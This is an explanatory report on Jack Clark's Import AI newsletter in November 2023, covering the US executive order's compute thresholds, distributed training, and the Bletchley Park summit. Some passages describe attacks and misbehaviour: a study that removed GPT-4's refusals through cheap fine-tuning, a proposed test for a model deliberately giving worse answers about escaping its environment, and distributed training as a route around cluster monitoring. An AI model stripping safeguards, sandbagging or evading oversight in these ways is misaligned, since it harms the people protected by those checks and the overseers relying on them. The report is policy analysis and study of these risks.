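# Import AI in November 2023: the US executive order, the Bletchley Park summit and the OpenAI board crisis

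## The newsletter, its author and the issues of November 2023

*Import AI* is a weekly newsletter about artificial intelligence research. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, has written it since 2016 and had reached issue 452 by early April 2026. He published issues 346 to 351 between 30 October and 3 December 2023, a period that included the US executive order on AI, the Bletchley Park summit and the OpenAI board crisis.

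On 30 October 2023, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which gave US federal agencies a long set of instructions about AI. The British government held its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November, according to the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*. The board of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November, and the company announced late on 21 November that he would return.

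In these six issues Clark mentioned the executive order twice and the summit twice, each time in no more than a sentence. He did not mention Altman's dismissal. Any account of his views on that month's events therefore has to rely mostly on what he wrote about related subjects, and has to distinguish what he wrote from what can be inferred from it.

### What Import AI is

In *Things will be weird. Be not afraid*, the about page for Import AI, Clark says the newsletter's purpose is to document the frontier of AI research and analyse what might follow from it. He thinks the greatest challenge of the century is to make a fast-moving technical world "legible" to many people. He believes that if people close these gaps in information, they will also build what a society needs to stay stable.

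The newsletter's readership grew quickly, though no figure dates from November 2023. The OECD's *Jack Clark*, a biography for a 2022 event, puts it at more than 25,000. *About*, an undated page on Clark's website, puts it at 70,000 people each week. The page lists positions that Clark held until 2024, so the larger figure dates from 2024 or later. The readership in November 2023 was probably between the two.

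An issue normally has four or five items and ends with a short story. Most items summarize a new research paper, with a headline, a joking line beneath it, an account of what the researchers did, and a link. In *Import AI 349*, for example, Clark covered a paper on GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Researchers at the University of Illinois and Stanford tested whether a customer could remove the training that makes the model refuse harmful requests. They collected prompts that broke OpenAI's terms of service and used an uncensored version of Llama 2, a model from Facebook, to write answers. Then they trained GPT-4 further on these examples through OpenAI's own fine-tuning service. As few as 340 examples were enough to remove the refusals. The altered model completed harmful prompts 94.9% of the time, compared with 6.8% for the ordinary one, and the whole project cost about $245.

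A paragraph labelled "Why this matters" follows, in which Clark gives his own judgement. For the GPT-4 paper, he wondered whether companies should sell open-ended access to powerful models over the internet, since a skilled attacker might always find a way around the safeguards. He suggested building more safety into the model itself and checking who customers are before giving them access to the versions that are easy to hack. Of the 27 items in issues 346 to 351, 25 have such a note. These notes are the best evidence of what he thought about policy, because in them he often moves from a narrow technical result to a claim about politics. In *Import AI 348*, for instance, Clark (2023) reported that the Chinese start-up 01.ai had released Yi-34B. The model scored 76.3 on a common test of knowledge and reasoning, compared with 68.9 for Llama 2. His note was about what happens to AI policy when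 strong developers appear in more than one country.

The closing stories run under the title "Tech Tales", and Clark adds a line on what inspired each one. In the issue 348 story, a narrator in 2030 searches old archives for text people wrote before language models filled the internet, much as makers of precise instruments once looked for steel made before the first nuclear tests. The stories are fiction and are not reliable evidence of policy positions.

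Clark also occasionally writes longer essays. He opened *Import AI 351* with one about how much control anyone has over the course of AI, under the heading "Import (A)Ideas". Much later, in *Import AI 410*, he described a series with nearly the same name as an "occasional longer form essay series".

The newsletter also covers business news. Issue 348 has an item on the German start-up Aleph Alpha, which had raised more than $500 million, and in *Import AI 350* Clark wrote about the launch of Kyutai, a French laboratory with €300 million. Clark wrote about companies when he thought that money or strategy was changing the field, so an exclusive focus on research papers does not explain the absence of OpenAI's crisis. Boardroom disputes are a different kind of news, though, and none of the 27 items covers one.

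### Clark's career and his stake in the events

Clark began as a technology journalist. He covered distributed systems (software that runs across many computers) for *The Register* and neural networks for Bloomberg, and he jokes that he was the world's only reporter on each beat. He then joined OpenAI, where he was director of strategy and communications and later policy director. In January 2021, he and other former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic. In *About*, written when he was Anthropic's head of policy, Clark also lists a seat on the US National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee from 2021 to 2024, and work for the OECD and the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank.

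He had a stake in all three events. The executive order imposed reporting duties on developers of large models like those Anthropic trains, so the government was regulating his company. He was also one of its outside advisers on AI, through the advisory committee, while it drew up the order.

Anthropic also attended the Bletchley Park summit, where its chief executive, Dario Amodei, spoke about the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for handling more dangerous models. Anthropic's *Thoughts on the US Executive Order, G7 Code of Conduct* (2023), a post of 5 November, presents the policy as a possible prototype for regulation, though not a substitute for it. The company did not mention Clark in its account of the summit, but it disclosed that the British government's new testing body had already been trying out Anthropic's models in private.

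He had a more direct interest in OpenAI, his former employer and Anthropic's competitor. Trouble there could send customers and staff to Anthropic. Anything he published about Altman's dismissal would have been a comment by a rival's co-founder on OpenAI's leadership. That gave him an obvious reason to stay silent, whatever he thought, so his silence is poor evidence of indifference.

At least once, Clark's judgement in the newsletter matched his company's position in Washington. In *Import AI 346*, Clark (2023) described a British plan to spend almost a billion pounds on a national supercomputer. He compared it with the National AI Research Resource, a US scheme to give academic researchers computing power, and called the two ideas equally sensible. Six days later Anthropic welcomed the executive order's pilot of the US scheme and wrote that it had supported the idea since the company's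 founding. This doesn't show that the company's interest produced his opinion, since public computing for universities would benefit others too, and Clark may well have brought the view to Anthropic. But he did not mention in issue 346 that his employer was campaigning for the scheme he praised.

Clark does not say in any of the six archived issues that he works for Anthropic, even when he lists it among large American AI developers in issues 348 and 350. The Substack page about the newsletter gives his job, so he was not hiding it, and regular readers presumably knew.

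### Frontier AI, compute and FLOP

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, which only a few companies can build. Politicians and officials used the phrase constantly in the autumn of 2023. In *Import AI 347*, Clark advised readers to think of frontier AI as "hard political power". He used the term loosely in issue 348, where he counted LLaMa as a frontier model while remarking that people had shrunk it to run on small devices.

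Compute is the computing power that developers use to train or run a model. Clark wrote in issue 348 that 01.ai might join the leading developers despite China's "tricky domestic compute situation", by which he meant that Chinese companies had trouble getting enough advanced chips.

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, a single arithmetic step such as multiplying two decimal numbers. The size of a training run is the total number of these steps, its training compute. (Engineers also use a nearly identical abbreviation for operations per second, which measures how fast a chip is. A total and a speed are easy to confuse here.) There is a rough formula for the total:

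training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the word fragments it trains on. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, one multiplication and one addition, and about four more to calculate how to adjust the parameters. The largest Llama 2 model has 70 billion parameters, and Facebook trained it on 2 trillion tokens, which comes to about 8.4 × 10^23 FLOPs.

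The most important number in the executive order is 10^26 FLOPs, about 120 times the figure for Llama 2. The Biden administration wanted to know about models that took more than this to train, as Clark (2024) explained the following April in *Import AI 367*. A leading AI chip of 2023 could perform very roughly 10^15 operations a second, so 10,000 of them would need about 116 days to reach that total at full speed, and real training runs are a good deal slower. A project of that size seemed to need a very large building full of chips, and much of the argument for regulating AI through compute rests on the hope that such buildings are hard to hide.

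### Issues 346 to 351

The table gives the main items in each issue and every place where Clark named one of the three events.

| Issue | Date | Main items | Mentions of the three events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 346 | 30 October 2023 | British government assessment of generative AI, with Prime Minister Rishi Sunak's speech on AI; a neural network that learns rules as people do; a simulator for training robots; a 3-trillion-token dataset | Summit: one sentence, as an event "this week" |
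| 347 | 6 November 2023 | NVIDIA's language models for chip designers; real-time voice conversion; ethnic-minority recognition software from the Chinese company Hikvision; a policy paper on AI risk by well-known academics | Order and summit: both in one sentence, beside the G7 code of conduct for AI companies |
| 348 | 13 November 2023 | DeepMind's levels of artificial general intelligence; smart glasses; robots under the control of brain signals; the Yi models; Aleph Alpha's funding | None |
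| 349 | 20 November 2023 | DeepMind's weather forecaster; grants for tests of AI agents; a game world for training agents; removing GPT-4's safeguards; DeepMind's method for training across separate clusters | None |
| 350 | 27 November 2023 | Detecting pancreatic cancer from scans; automated model design at Facebook; security flaws in an image-recognition system; Kyutai | None |
| 351 | 3 December 2023 | Essay on control and inevitability; an anonymous network for sharing models; Vitalik Buterin on AI risk; a contest for training algorithms; a mathematics prize | Order: one sentence, as an example of growing control over AI |

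Three of the 27 items name at least one of the events. The dates explain some of the omissions. Issue 346 came out on the day Biden signed the order, so Clark could hardly have covered it there. Issue 347 was his first chance to discuss both the order and the summit, and he used them as background to the academics' policy paper.

The dates are less helpful in explaining the coverage of OpenAI. Issue 349 appeared on the Monday after Altman's dismissal, when his future was still unsettled, and Clark may have finished writing it before the weekend. One of its items is about the weakness of OpenAI's safeguards. Issue 350 appeared on 27 November, six days after OpenAI announced Altman's return, but it mentions the company only in that list of American developers. In issue 351 Clark introduced his essay as a response to recent technical progress and to "broader events in the field", without saying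 which events. He may well have meant the OpenAI crisis, but that is a guess.

Clark wrote two other passages that relate to the events, though he did not name them. In issue 346 he listed Sunak's proposals, including an AI Safety Institute, a government body to test advanced models. In issue 349 he argued that distributed training, in which one model is trained on several clusters of chips in different places, would weaken any policy that depends on monitoring the largest clusters. That argument applies to the executive order, although he did not cite it there.

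### The archive and the Substack originals

All of this is based on the copies of the issues on Clark's own site, jack-clark.net. Clark had moved publication to Substack, a newsletter platform, by *Import AI 320*, and the archived issues of November 2023 include a line telling readers that the issues appear first on Substack. An opening note or a late correction could therefore exist in one version but not the other.

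The Substack and archived texts of Clark's *Import AI 367* overlap in a passage on distributed training, where they match word for word. This is some reason to trust the archive, but a few sentences from April 2024 are not enough to show that Clark copied every issue in full.

Clark put the phrase "AI policy is a political campaign" in the title of issue 347, but it does not appear in the archived text. He most likely wrote it as a livelier title for his item on the academics' paper, which treats AI policy as a struggle for power. It is also possible that the archived text is missing a passage.

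The archive runs from issue 345 to *Import AI 353* with no extra posts in between. Clark did not discuss the OpenAI crisis in issues 352 or 353 either, so deadlines alone do not explain its absence from the free newsletter. He gives paying subscribers early access to special essays and later releases only some of them to the public, so the archive might not include anything he wrote for subscribers about Altman's dismissal.

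## Executive Order 14110 and regulation by computing power

The executive order ran to more than 100 pages, most of which had nothing to do with the size of models. Section 4.2, the part that bears on Clark's writing, required the Secretary of Commerce to make companies report on their largest AI models. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act for this, a 1950 law that lets a president direct private industry for national defence.

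### What section 4.2 required

The reporting duty applied to any company developing, or showing an intent to develop, a "dual-use foundation model", roughly a large general-purpose model capable enough to threaten national security. The text in the Federal Register (2023) required the company to report its training plans, how it protected training from attack, who held the model's weights (its trained parameters) and how it protected them. The company also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to get harmful behaviour out of a model. Until the government wrote guidance for such tests, this included the results of any tests the company had run on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, attempts to influence events, and a model's ability to copy itself.

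Separately, anyone who acquired, built or owned a very large computing cluster had to report its location and computing power.

The Commerce Department was to define which models and clusters counted, and to revise the definition regularly. Until then, two interim tests applied:

- **Models:** more than 10^26 operations in training, or more than 10^23 if the training data was mainly biological sequences such as DNA.
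- **Clusters:** machines in a single data centre, with a network faster than 100 gigabits per second and a theoretical peak of 10^20 operations per second.

The order could require a company to report a model without requiring the owner of the cluster that trained it to report the cluster. A cluster at the 10^20 line, running at 40% of its peak, would reach 10^26 operations in about 29 days. A cluster a fifth of that size, which would not have to be reported, would take about five months.

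The order also told Commerce to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models. A model met the interim test for these rules only if it both needed more than 10^26 operations and was trained on a cluster of the kind just described, in one data centre.

None of this amounted to a licence. A company could train as large a model as it liked, provided it told the government.

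### What Clark wrote about the order

The newsletter covered almost none of this. Clark mentioned the order only in passing in issue 347, a day after Anthropic had published its own summary.

Clark said slightly more in issue 351, in an item about Shoggoth Systems, a peer-to-peer network on which people could anonymously publish software and AI models. Its stated purpose was to fight censorship. Its developer was an account called netrunner, which Clark noted could be one person or many. He used the project to illustrate a rule about AI policy, that "every action has an equal and opposite reaction". He argued that if a government requires a licence to develop something, people will find a way to develop it untraceably. He cited the order, the EU's draft law and China's rules on generative models as examples of the push for control.

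Shoggoth Systems is weak evidence for the rule. The order required reports, not licences, and the network was meant for distributing models that somebody had already trained. A developer hiding a model trained with more than 10^26 operations would have to conceal an enormous amount of computing, and an anonymous download site would not help with that. The rule is still plausible, and two weeks earlier Clark had described a technique that might one day help people hide the training.

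### How DiLoCo works

The technique was DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication training, which Clark covered in issue 349 as a threat to policies that rely on monitoring the largest clusters. The order's cluster test is one such policy, since it counts only machines in a single data centre.

Developers put their chips in one place for a technical reason. In ordinary training, each chip works on a different part of the data and calculates a gradient, which gives the direction in which to adjust the model's parameters to reduce its errors. The chips then pool their gradients before taking the next step. They do this at every step, so they need very fast connections. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, found a way to pool results much less often. Their method has two loops, one inside the other:

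1. Each cluster receives a copy of the same model and its own share of the training data.
2. Each cluster trains its copy alone for several hundred steps. This is the inner loop, and it uses AdamW, the standard algorithm for turning gradients into adjustments.
3. Each cluster subtracts its new parameters from those it started with. The average of these differences across all *k* clusters is the "outer gradient": Δ = (1/*k*) × Σ(θ_start − θ_i), where θ_i stands for the parameters that cluster *i* ended with.
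4. The outer loop applies this average to the shared model using Nesterov momentum, a method that carries over part of earlier updates. If several rounds in a row point the same way, the model moves further in that direction.
5. Every cluster receives the updated model, and the process repeats.

In the main experiment, eight separate clusters, which the paper calls workers, went through 128 rounds of 500 steps each. DiLoCo pooled their results once per round, or 128 times, while ordinary training would have done so 64,000 times. This is why the paper reports 500 times less communication.

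The researchers measured quality by perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. DiLoCo scored 15.02, compared with 15.30 for ordinary training that used the same amount of data and computation and pooled at every step. Ordinary training did better than DiLoCo, at 14.72, when it took eight times as many steps in sequence, but this took eight times as long. Pooling every 1,000 steps instead of every 50 raised DiLoCo's perplexity by only 2.9%. Adding workers beyond eight brought little further improvement.

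Clark's main reservation was that the models were small, with 60, 150 and 400 million parameters, while commercial models had tens or hundreds of billions. He thought readers had reason to be sceptical until someone showed that DiLoCo worked at scale. Going by the paper's settings, training the largest model took roughly 7 × 10^20 FLOPs, about 1/150,000 of the order's threshold. The claim in issue 349's title, that distributed training "breaks AI policy", was much stronger than the item itself.

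He concluded that the more viable distributed training becomes, "the harder it becomes to govern the AI sector using blunt tools". Under section 4.2, a company that split a run of 10^26 operations across eight sites would still have had to report it, because the model test had no condition about location. The cluster test was easier to avoid, because eight sites just below the threshold would each have gone unreported. A foreign customer who split a run in this way would also have fallen outside the interim test for cloud companies. Distributed training would have left the main reporting duty intact but made it harder to catch a company that ignored it, which is a serious but not fatal weakness in a system that relies on self-reporting.

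### From 400 million parameters to 72 billion

Clark ended the item by asking whether such methods would work above a billion parameters, whether distributed training would give worse results at the largest scales, how much clusters and machines could differ, and what penalty came with adding more clusters. Most of these questions now have at least partial answers.

Developers passed a billion parameters within a year. In *Import AI 384*, Clark described a preliminary result from the start-up Nous Research, which had trained a model with 1.2 billion parameters using 857 times less communication than usual. He thought it "could be a big deal, or could be a nothingburger". Another start-up, Prime Intellect, then used DiLoCo to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters. Clark followed it, among other distributed runs, in *Import AI 387*. *Covenant-72B* (March 2026) reported what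 its developers called the largest collaborative decentralized run up to that point. Participants could join or leave freely over ordinary internet connections.

The table compares these runs with the order's threshold, assuming six operations per parameter per token. The last model, Pluralis-8B, comes from a later experiment with consumer hardware.

| Model | Year | Parameters | Tokens | Training compute (FLOPs) | Shortfall from 10^26 |
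|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest DiLoCo model | 2023 | 400 million | about 280 billion | 7 × 10^20 | about 150,000 times |
| INTELLECT-1 | 2024 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 | about 1,700 times |
| Covenant-72B | 2026 | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | about 210 times |
| Pluralis-8B | 2026 | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 2.6 × 10^22 | about 3,900 times |

Adding clusters makes training less efficient. *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that going from one cluster to eight is like losing a third of the computing power. The estimate uses figures from *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025), a follow-up study of DiLoCo. If the trend continued, a run on 10,000 clusters would need six times as much computation as a centralized one to reach the same quality.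 That is a large increase, but people with access to idle machines could still manage it.

The best evidence on mixing machines comes from Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) at Pluralis Research, in *Agora*. They trained Pluralis-8B over 40 days on 330 contributors' machines, most of them with consumer graphics chips. Machines joined 669 times and left 607 times during the run, which still achieved 63% of the efficiency of a conventional cluster. Unlike in DiLoCo, each participant holds only a slice of the model, and nobody has all of it. This matters for regulation because Section 4.2 asked companies who possessed a model's weights, a question with no simple answer for a network like this. Regulators could still question Pluralis, however, since it ran the service that admitted machines to the network.

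The techniques therefore work at sizes that would have seemed ambitious in November 2023. Whether they threaten a threshold of 10^26 depends more on how much computing power volunteers and small companies can gather. According to Epoch AI, decentralized runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier models, but were still around 1,000 times smaller. If Covenant-72B's successors grew 20-fold a year, one of them would pass 10^26 in less than two years. But the largest active network that Epoch AI found would need to run continuously for about three and a half years to perform 10^26 operations. Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, had the most computing power of any such effort. At its peak it could have performed about 2 × 10^25 operations in 100 days, which is above the EU's threshold but well below the American one. Epoch AI expects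 decentralized projects to stay behind the frontier for the rest of the decade, but concludes that rules enforced through large data centres will not reach the models these projects can train.

Large companies could also split a run among their own sites. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) treats this as a separate problem from training by volunteers, and it is probably an easier one for regulators. Companies would do it because several gigawatts of power are hard to find in one place, as Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* explains. *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* sketches a 10-gigawatt run across a dozen sites, though Epoch AI, which published it, expects developers to build bigger data centres first. The largest sites already hold the equivalent of about 300,000 leading chips of 2023, several times the order's threshold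 for computing clusters, so splitting a run among sites of that size would not hide any of them.

Clark's view has moved in the same direction. In April 2024 he was still presenting a new distributed method from Google as a way of "breaking AI policy". By January 2026, in *Import AI 439*, Clark (2026) accepted that such runs would probably never rival the largest ones, and was more interested in who might benefit, such as universities and governments that could pool their chips. Two months later, in *ImportAI 449*, he pointed out that Covenant-72B had used perhaps 160 chips, while frontier models used tens or hundreds of thousands. It scored 67.1 on a widely used knowledge test, slightly above the 65.7 scored by Llama 2, a 2023 model. He called that "a long way from the frontier". Issue 349's doubts about the scale of distributed training have held up better than its title.

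### What the thresholds cost in money

In a short post in March 2024, *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, Clark took the thresholds more seriously than he had in the newsletter the previous November. He asked how much a company would have to spend on computing to cross either one. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model above 10^25 FLOPs is presumed to pose "systemic risk", and its developer has to test it and report serious incidents.

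He started with the H100, then NVIDIA's best chip, which can perform about 2 × 10^15 operations a second at low numerical precision. He assumed that a well-run project would get 40% of that:

- 2 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 8 × 10^14 operations per second, or 2.88 × 10^18 per hour
- 10^26 ÷ (2.88 × 10^18) = 34.7 million chip-hours
- 34.7 million × $2 an hour = $69 million
- $69 million × 1.5, to allow for bugs and failed work = about $104 million

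A run of 10^25 operations costs a tenth as much, about $10.4 million. (The post's line for 10^25 mistakenly shows a division of 1e26, but its answer, 3.47 million chip-hours, is correct for 1e25.) As a check, Clark repeated the 10^26 calculation for NVIDIA's previous chip, the A100, and got $119 million without allowing for failures.

The result depends on the assumed precision. Many developers in 2024 trained at a higher precision, at which an H100 is about half as fast, so 10^26 operations would have cost them nearer $200 million. The figures also leave out salaries and the experiments that precede a big run. They are still good enough to compare the two thresholds, which was Clark's purpose. He reasoned that very few American companies had spent $100 million on a single run, while many companies, probably including France's Mistral, had spent more than $10 million. He predicted that the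 EU would have to regulate "far more companies/AI systems than it anticipated".

Clark seems to have been right about AI systems. When negotiators agreed the law in December 2023, the European Commission named only OpenAI's GPT-4 and, probably, Google's Gemini as models above the threshold. By June 2025 Epoch AI had counted more than 30 such models worldwide. The evidence is weaker for companies, because a handful of developers made many of those models and some of the models may never have gone on sale in Europe. A proper test would need the number of companies that have notified the Commission. Clark's reasoning is helped by the fact that chips get cheaper to use each year, so more companies can afford a fixed number of operations.

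### The case for thresholds and the objections

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler made the most careful case for such rules in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). They argued that training compute was the best available way to identify models that deserve a closer look. More compute generally means a more capable model, and capability is related to risk. A developer can estimate the figure before training starts, and outsiders can check it. A high threshold also exempts nearly all developers, since only rich companies can reach it. But Heim and Koessler considered compute a poor guide to how dangerous a particular model is, and wanted governments to use it only as a first filter, to trigger notification and testing. Section 4.2 of the order used compute in roughly this way.

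Critics doubt that compute thresholds identify the right models. Sara Hooker, in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), argued that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changing quickly. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, used about 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which comes to roughly 3.3 × 10^24 FLOPs. That is about a third of the EU's threshold and a thirtieth of the American one, yet the model rivalled the best that American companies were selling a few months earlier. Developers can also improve a finished model by letting it compute for longer when it answers, which a count of training operations does not include.

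This seems a more serious objection than Clark's. Splitting a training run across several sites makes it slower or more expensive, whereas a more efficient method saves the developer money and brings the run under the threshold without any intent to evade it. The order partly addressed this by giving Commerce the power to revise the definitions. But a lower threshold would cover many harmless models along with the efficient ones, and would lose the advantage of exempting nearly everyone.

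### What happened to the order

The order lasted less than fifteen months. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* records that Donald Trump rescinded it on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office. The rules ended because of an election, not because of the technical ways around them that Clark had written about, such as distributed training and efficient models.

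The order's computing threshold survives in California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025. The law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. Its heaviest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so a small company with one very large model has fewer obligations. Unlike Biden's order, SB 53 is a statute, so a new governor cannot revoke it by signature alone.

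In June 2026 Trump signed his own order on testing advanced models, Executive Order 14409. Arnold & Porter's *New executive order marks a shift toward hands on AI oversight* (2026), a law firm's analysis, describes a voluntary framework in which a developer can ask the government whether a model counts as a "covered frontier model", and can give officials access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order states that this must not be read as a mandatory licence. A commentary on the forum LessWrong, *Trump signs executive order for AI testing prior to frontier*, doubts that the framework is voluntary in practice, arguing that no leading company could realistically stay out. It also quotes Dean Ball, a policy analyst who had advised the Trump White House on AI, on the government's plan to classify its method for choosing the models. Ball guessed that the secrecy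 would hide officials' failure to agree on any threshold better than 10^26 FLOPs.

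## The Bletchley Park summit and AI policy as a contest for power

The executive order left companies to test their own models and report the results to the government. Clark had argued nearly four months earlier that a government should learn to run such tests itself, and Britain was about to try.

### Clark's plan for the British taskforce

In 2023 the British government set up the Foundation Model Taskforce, led by the technology investor Ian Hogarth, with about £100 million to spend. Clark wrote a plan for it, *What should the UK's £100 million Foundation Model Taskforce do?* (2023), while on paternity leave from Anthropic. He posted it on 5 July, republished it five days later in *Import AI 334*, and warned that it might not match his employer's views.

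He ranked the possible jobs from P0, without which the taskforce would do nothing useful, to P3, which was optional:

- P0: Be able to put any question to any frontier model. An API, the connection through which outside software uses a model, would do for about 90% of this work. The taskforce would need to run a model itself only where no API existed, for instance after a leak.
- P1: Develop tests for misuse, such as help with biological or computer attacks, and for misalignment, where a model's behaviour departs from what its developers intended.
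- P2: Study effects on society, improve the science of testing, suggest regulations, and bring experts together every six months to describe the state of the field.
- P3: Give out grants.

One use he had in mind for P0 was to make testing a condition of release. A company would announce a new model, and the government would agree to its release only if government experts could first check the model for a particular misuse.

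Clark's example of a misalignment test looked for deception. Testers would ask a model about its closed environment and what it would take to break out. If the model seemed to give worse answers than it was capable of, it might have some crude understanding of its situation. Clark admitted that this sounded like science fiction and that the example might be wrong. He was much more certain that testing was hard. In hundreds of conversations, he had found policymakers assuming that good tests for fairness or biological risk already existed. A taskforce that tried to build them and struggled would at least correct that impression.

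His proposed staff totals 15 to 20 people, mostly engineers and researchers. He thought a government team without technical skill would get "brainwashed by technical industry actors". He expected companies to carry out "mass regulatory capture" by default, shaping the rules and influencing the people who write them to serve their own interests. He wanted governments to be able to measure frontier models before that happened.

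### Issue 346 and Sunak's speech

Issue 346 came out two days before the summit and opened with a British government assessment of generative AI, based partly on work by the intelligence services. Officials expected the technology to mostly amplify existing risks over the next 18 months, though it would sharply increase the speed and scale of some. They thought fraud, ransomware and child abuse images would get worse, and that openly released models spread dangerous abilities around the world. Terrorists might use AI for propaganda and planning, but would almost certainly still have trouble getting physical materials.

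In his note, Clark called modern AI systems "everything machines". Developers want a model that can respond sensibly to any request, and such a model can also respond to harmful ones. This explains well why misuse is so hard to design out, and the GPT-4 experiment he covered three weeks later fits the explanation. But it doesn't show how much harm to expect. The officials' point about materials, which Clark quoted but didn't discuss, bears on that question because a model can explain how to make a weapon without supplying the ingredients.

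Clark then discussed Rishi Sunak's speech of 26 October. He thought the prime minister had replaced politicians' usual optimism with "constructive pessimism". This reading is a little too gloomy, since Sunak called himself "unashamedly optimistic" near the start of the *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023). Clark quoted him on chemical and biological weapons and on the small chance that humanity could lose control of AI completely. He then listed four proposals: more expertise inside government through the taskforce, an AI Safety Institute, a global expert panel to report on the science, and the supercomputer.

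The first two were close to what Clark had asked for in July. The panel resembled the six-monthly report he had ranked P2. He had warned then that such reports could be "a kind of potemkin policy work", which feels like policy analysis to the people doing it but changes little. He did not repeat the warning in issue 346.

Clark also left out Sunak's statement that Britain would not "rush to regulate" a technology it did not yet understand. Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute objected to this in comments published by the University of Oxford (2023) on the day of the speech. He thought Sunak was ignoring years of research on AI's social and ethical risks, and that by waiting, the government would let the private sector become "the tail wagging the dog". This concern was very close to Clark's own fear in July, so it is surprising that he missed it.

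### What the summit produced

About 150 people from governments, companies, universities and civil society took part. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) lists four main results:

- On 1 November, 28 countries, including China, and the EU agreed the Bletchley Declaration. It recognized the risks of frontier AI and placed a particularly strong responsibility for safety on those who develop it, but it bound nobody to do anything specific.
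- On 2 November, a smaller group of governments and the leading companies agreed that governments should test the next generation of models before release. By the later count of AISI, as the British institute is known, 11 countries joined this agreement. China was not among them.
- Governments backed a "State of the Science" report under Yoshua Bengio, one of the world's best-known AI researchers.
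- South Korea and France would host the next summits.

Britain also launched its AI Safety Institute, which took over from the taskforce. Seven companies, including Anthropic, had published their safety policies a few days earlier.

This gave Clark most of what he had ranked P0 and P1. The taskforce had been working toward this since at least September, when its first progress report, the UK government's *Frontier AI Taskforce* (2023), described its mission as building a team that could "evaluate risk at the frontier of AI". None of this shows that Clark's plan had any influence, because many people in the field wanted governments to test models, and Hogarth's team could easily have reached the same view without him.

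The biggest difference was that the testing was voluntary. Clark had imagined a government that could withhold its agreement to a release, but the governments at Bletchley Park got a promise of cooperation instead. Several participants wanted to go further and put the companies' commitments into law. Others suggested that governments should presume a model dangerous until its developer proves it safe, or should start testing early in a training run. The British chair listed all these proposals for future summits.

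No known primary source places Clark at the summit or records anything he said there. Anthropic named only Dario Amodei as a speaker, and a City AM report from the week before, *Anthropic founder calls for a 'race to the top' in AI safety*, mentioned only that the company's chief executive would attend. Clark may have been one of the 150, but he did not say so in the newsletter, where his only comment on the summit in the days afterwards was the passing mention in issue 347.

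Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, attended the first day of the Bletchley Park summit and wrote about it for the Blavatnik School of Government. He thought it was more a conference than a summit and that both agreements were thin on detail, but that it had started a conversation nobody had when the internet was young. The main disagreement he saw was about which dangers deserved the effort. Some delegates feared human extinction, while others, notably from Meta, thought the risks were mild. Martin preferred to treat cyberattacks, biased public services and biological weapons as separate, manageable problems. He recalled that governments had once prepared for a "Cyber Pearl Harbor" that never came, while neglecting the software flaws that criminals were using every day.

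Another newsletter writer went through the declaration and the closing speech in detail that same month. He considered the summit a success, largely because it had secured two more summits, but was disappointed that Sunak had stopped talking about extinction. He was most encouraged by the companies' safety policies. *Import AI* covered none of this, although the newsletter format would have allowed it.

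### Issue 347 and "hard political power"

Clark gave the space to a short paper, "Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress", by a group of prominent academics including Bengio. They argued that humanity was putting a great deal of money and effort into making AI more powerful and far too little into making it safe. The table compares the demands Clark listed with what the US order and the summit had delivered by then.

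| Demand | Position in early November 2023 |
|---|---|
| Companies and governments spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use | Neither the order nor the summit set any such share |
| Developers commit to detailed scaling policies (rules for what must be in place before they build more powerful models), with independent scrutiny | Seven companies had published safety policies; outside scrutiny was voluntary |
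| Governments work on national and international safety standards | Summit participants agreed that common standards were needed |
| Governments require audits during training | Some participants proposed testing during training; the chair deferred it |
| Governments monitor large compute clusters | The US order required owners to report them |
| Governments consider licences, let regulators pause development, and control access to powerful models | The US order had no licence; participants discussed "gates" before release and deferred them |

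The academics were asking for much more than governments had done. Clark thought many of the recommendations were sensible, but his note was about why people were making them. He wrote that they looked like what happens when "existing political incumbents find their power base disrupted by a new political entrant". In his account, the incumbents are governments, and the entrant is the handful of companies building frontier models, which know things about the future of AI that nobody else does. Governments want to see these companies clearly and to be able to "nullify" them if they become a threat.

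He suspected that AI policy would be simpler if many more organizations were building such models. He said so few were doing so because governments had chosen not to invest in basic research and supercomputers, and he wanted people to spend more time acknowledging this "essential failure".

### Were governments trying to check a rival?

The first half of the theory fits the events well. The reports that the US order required, the new testing institute and the monitoring of clusters were all ways for governments to see what the companies were doing.

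There is much less evidence that governments wanted to nullify anything. Sunak had ruled out hurrying into regulation, and his officials deferred the proposals that would have let a government block a model. A ruling power that felt seriously threatened would probably have done more. The theory was also meant to explain a paper by academics, who had no political power to defend. It could explain why ministers were willing to listen to Bengio and his colleagues, but not why those researchers were worried. And a regulator's motives don't determine whether a rule is good. Audits during training might catch a dangerous model even if the politicians who ordered them cared mostly about their own authority.

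The theory is also convenient for an AI company such as Anthropic. If audits and licences are moves in a power struggle, a company can treat them as something to bargain over, and the question of whether its products are dangerous gets less attention.

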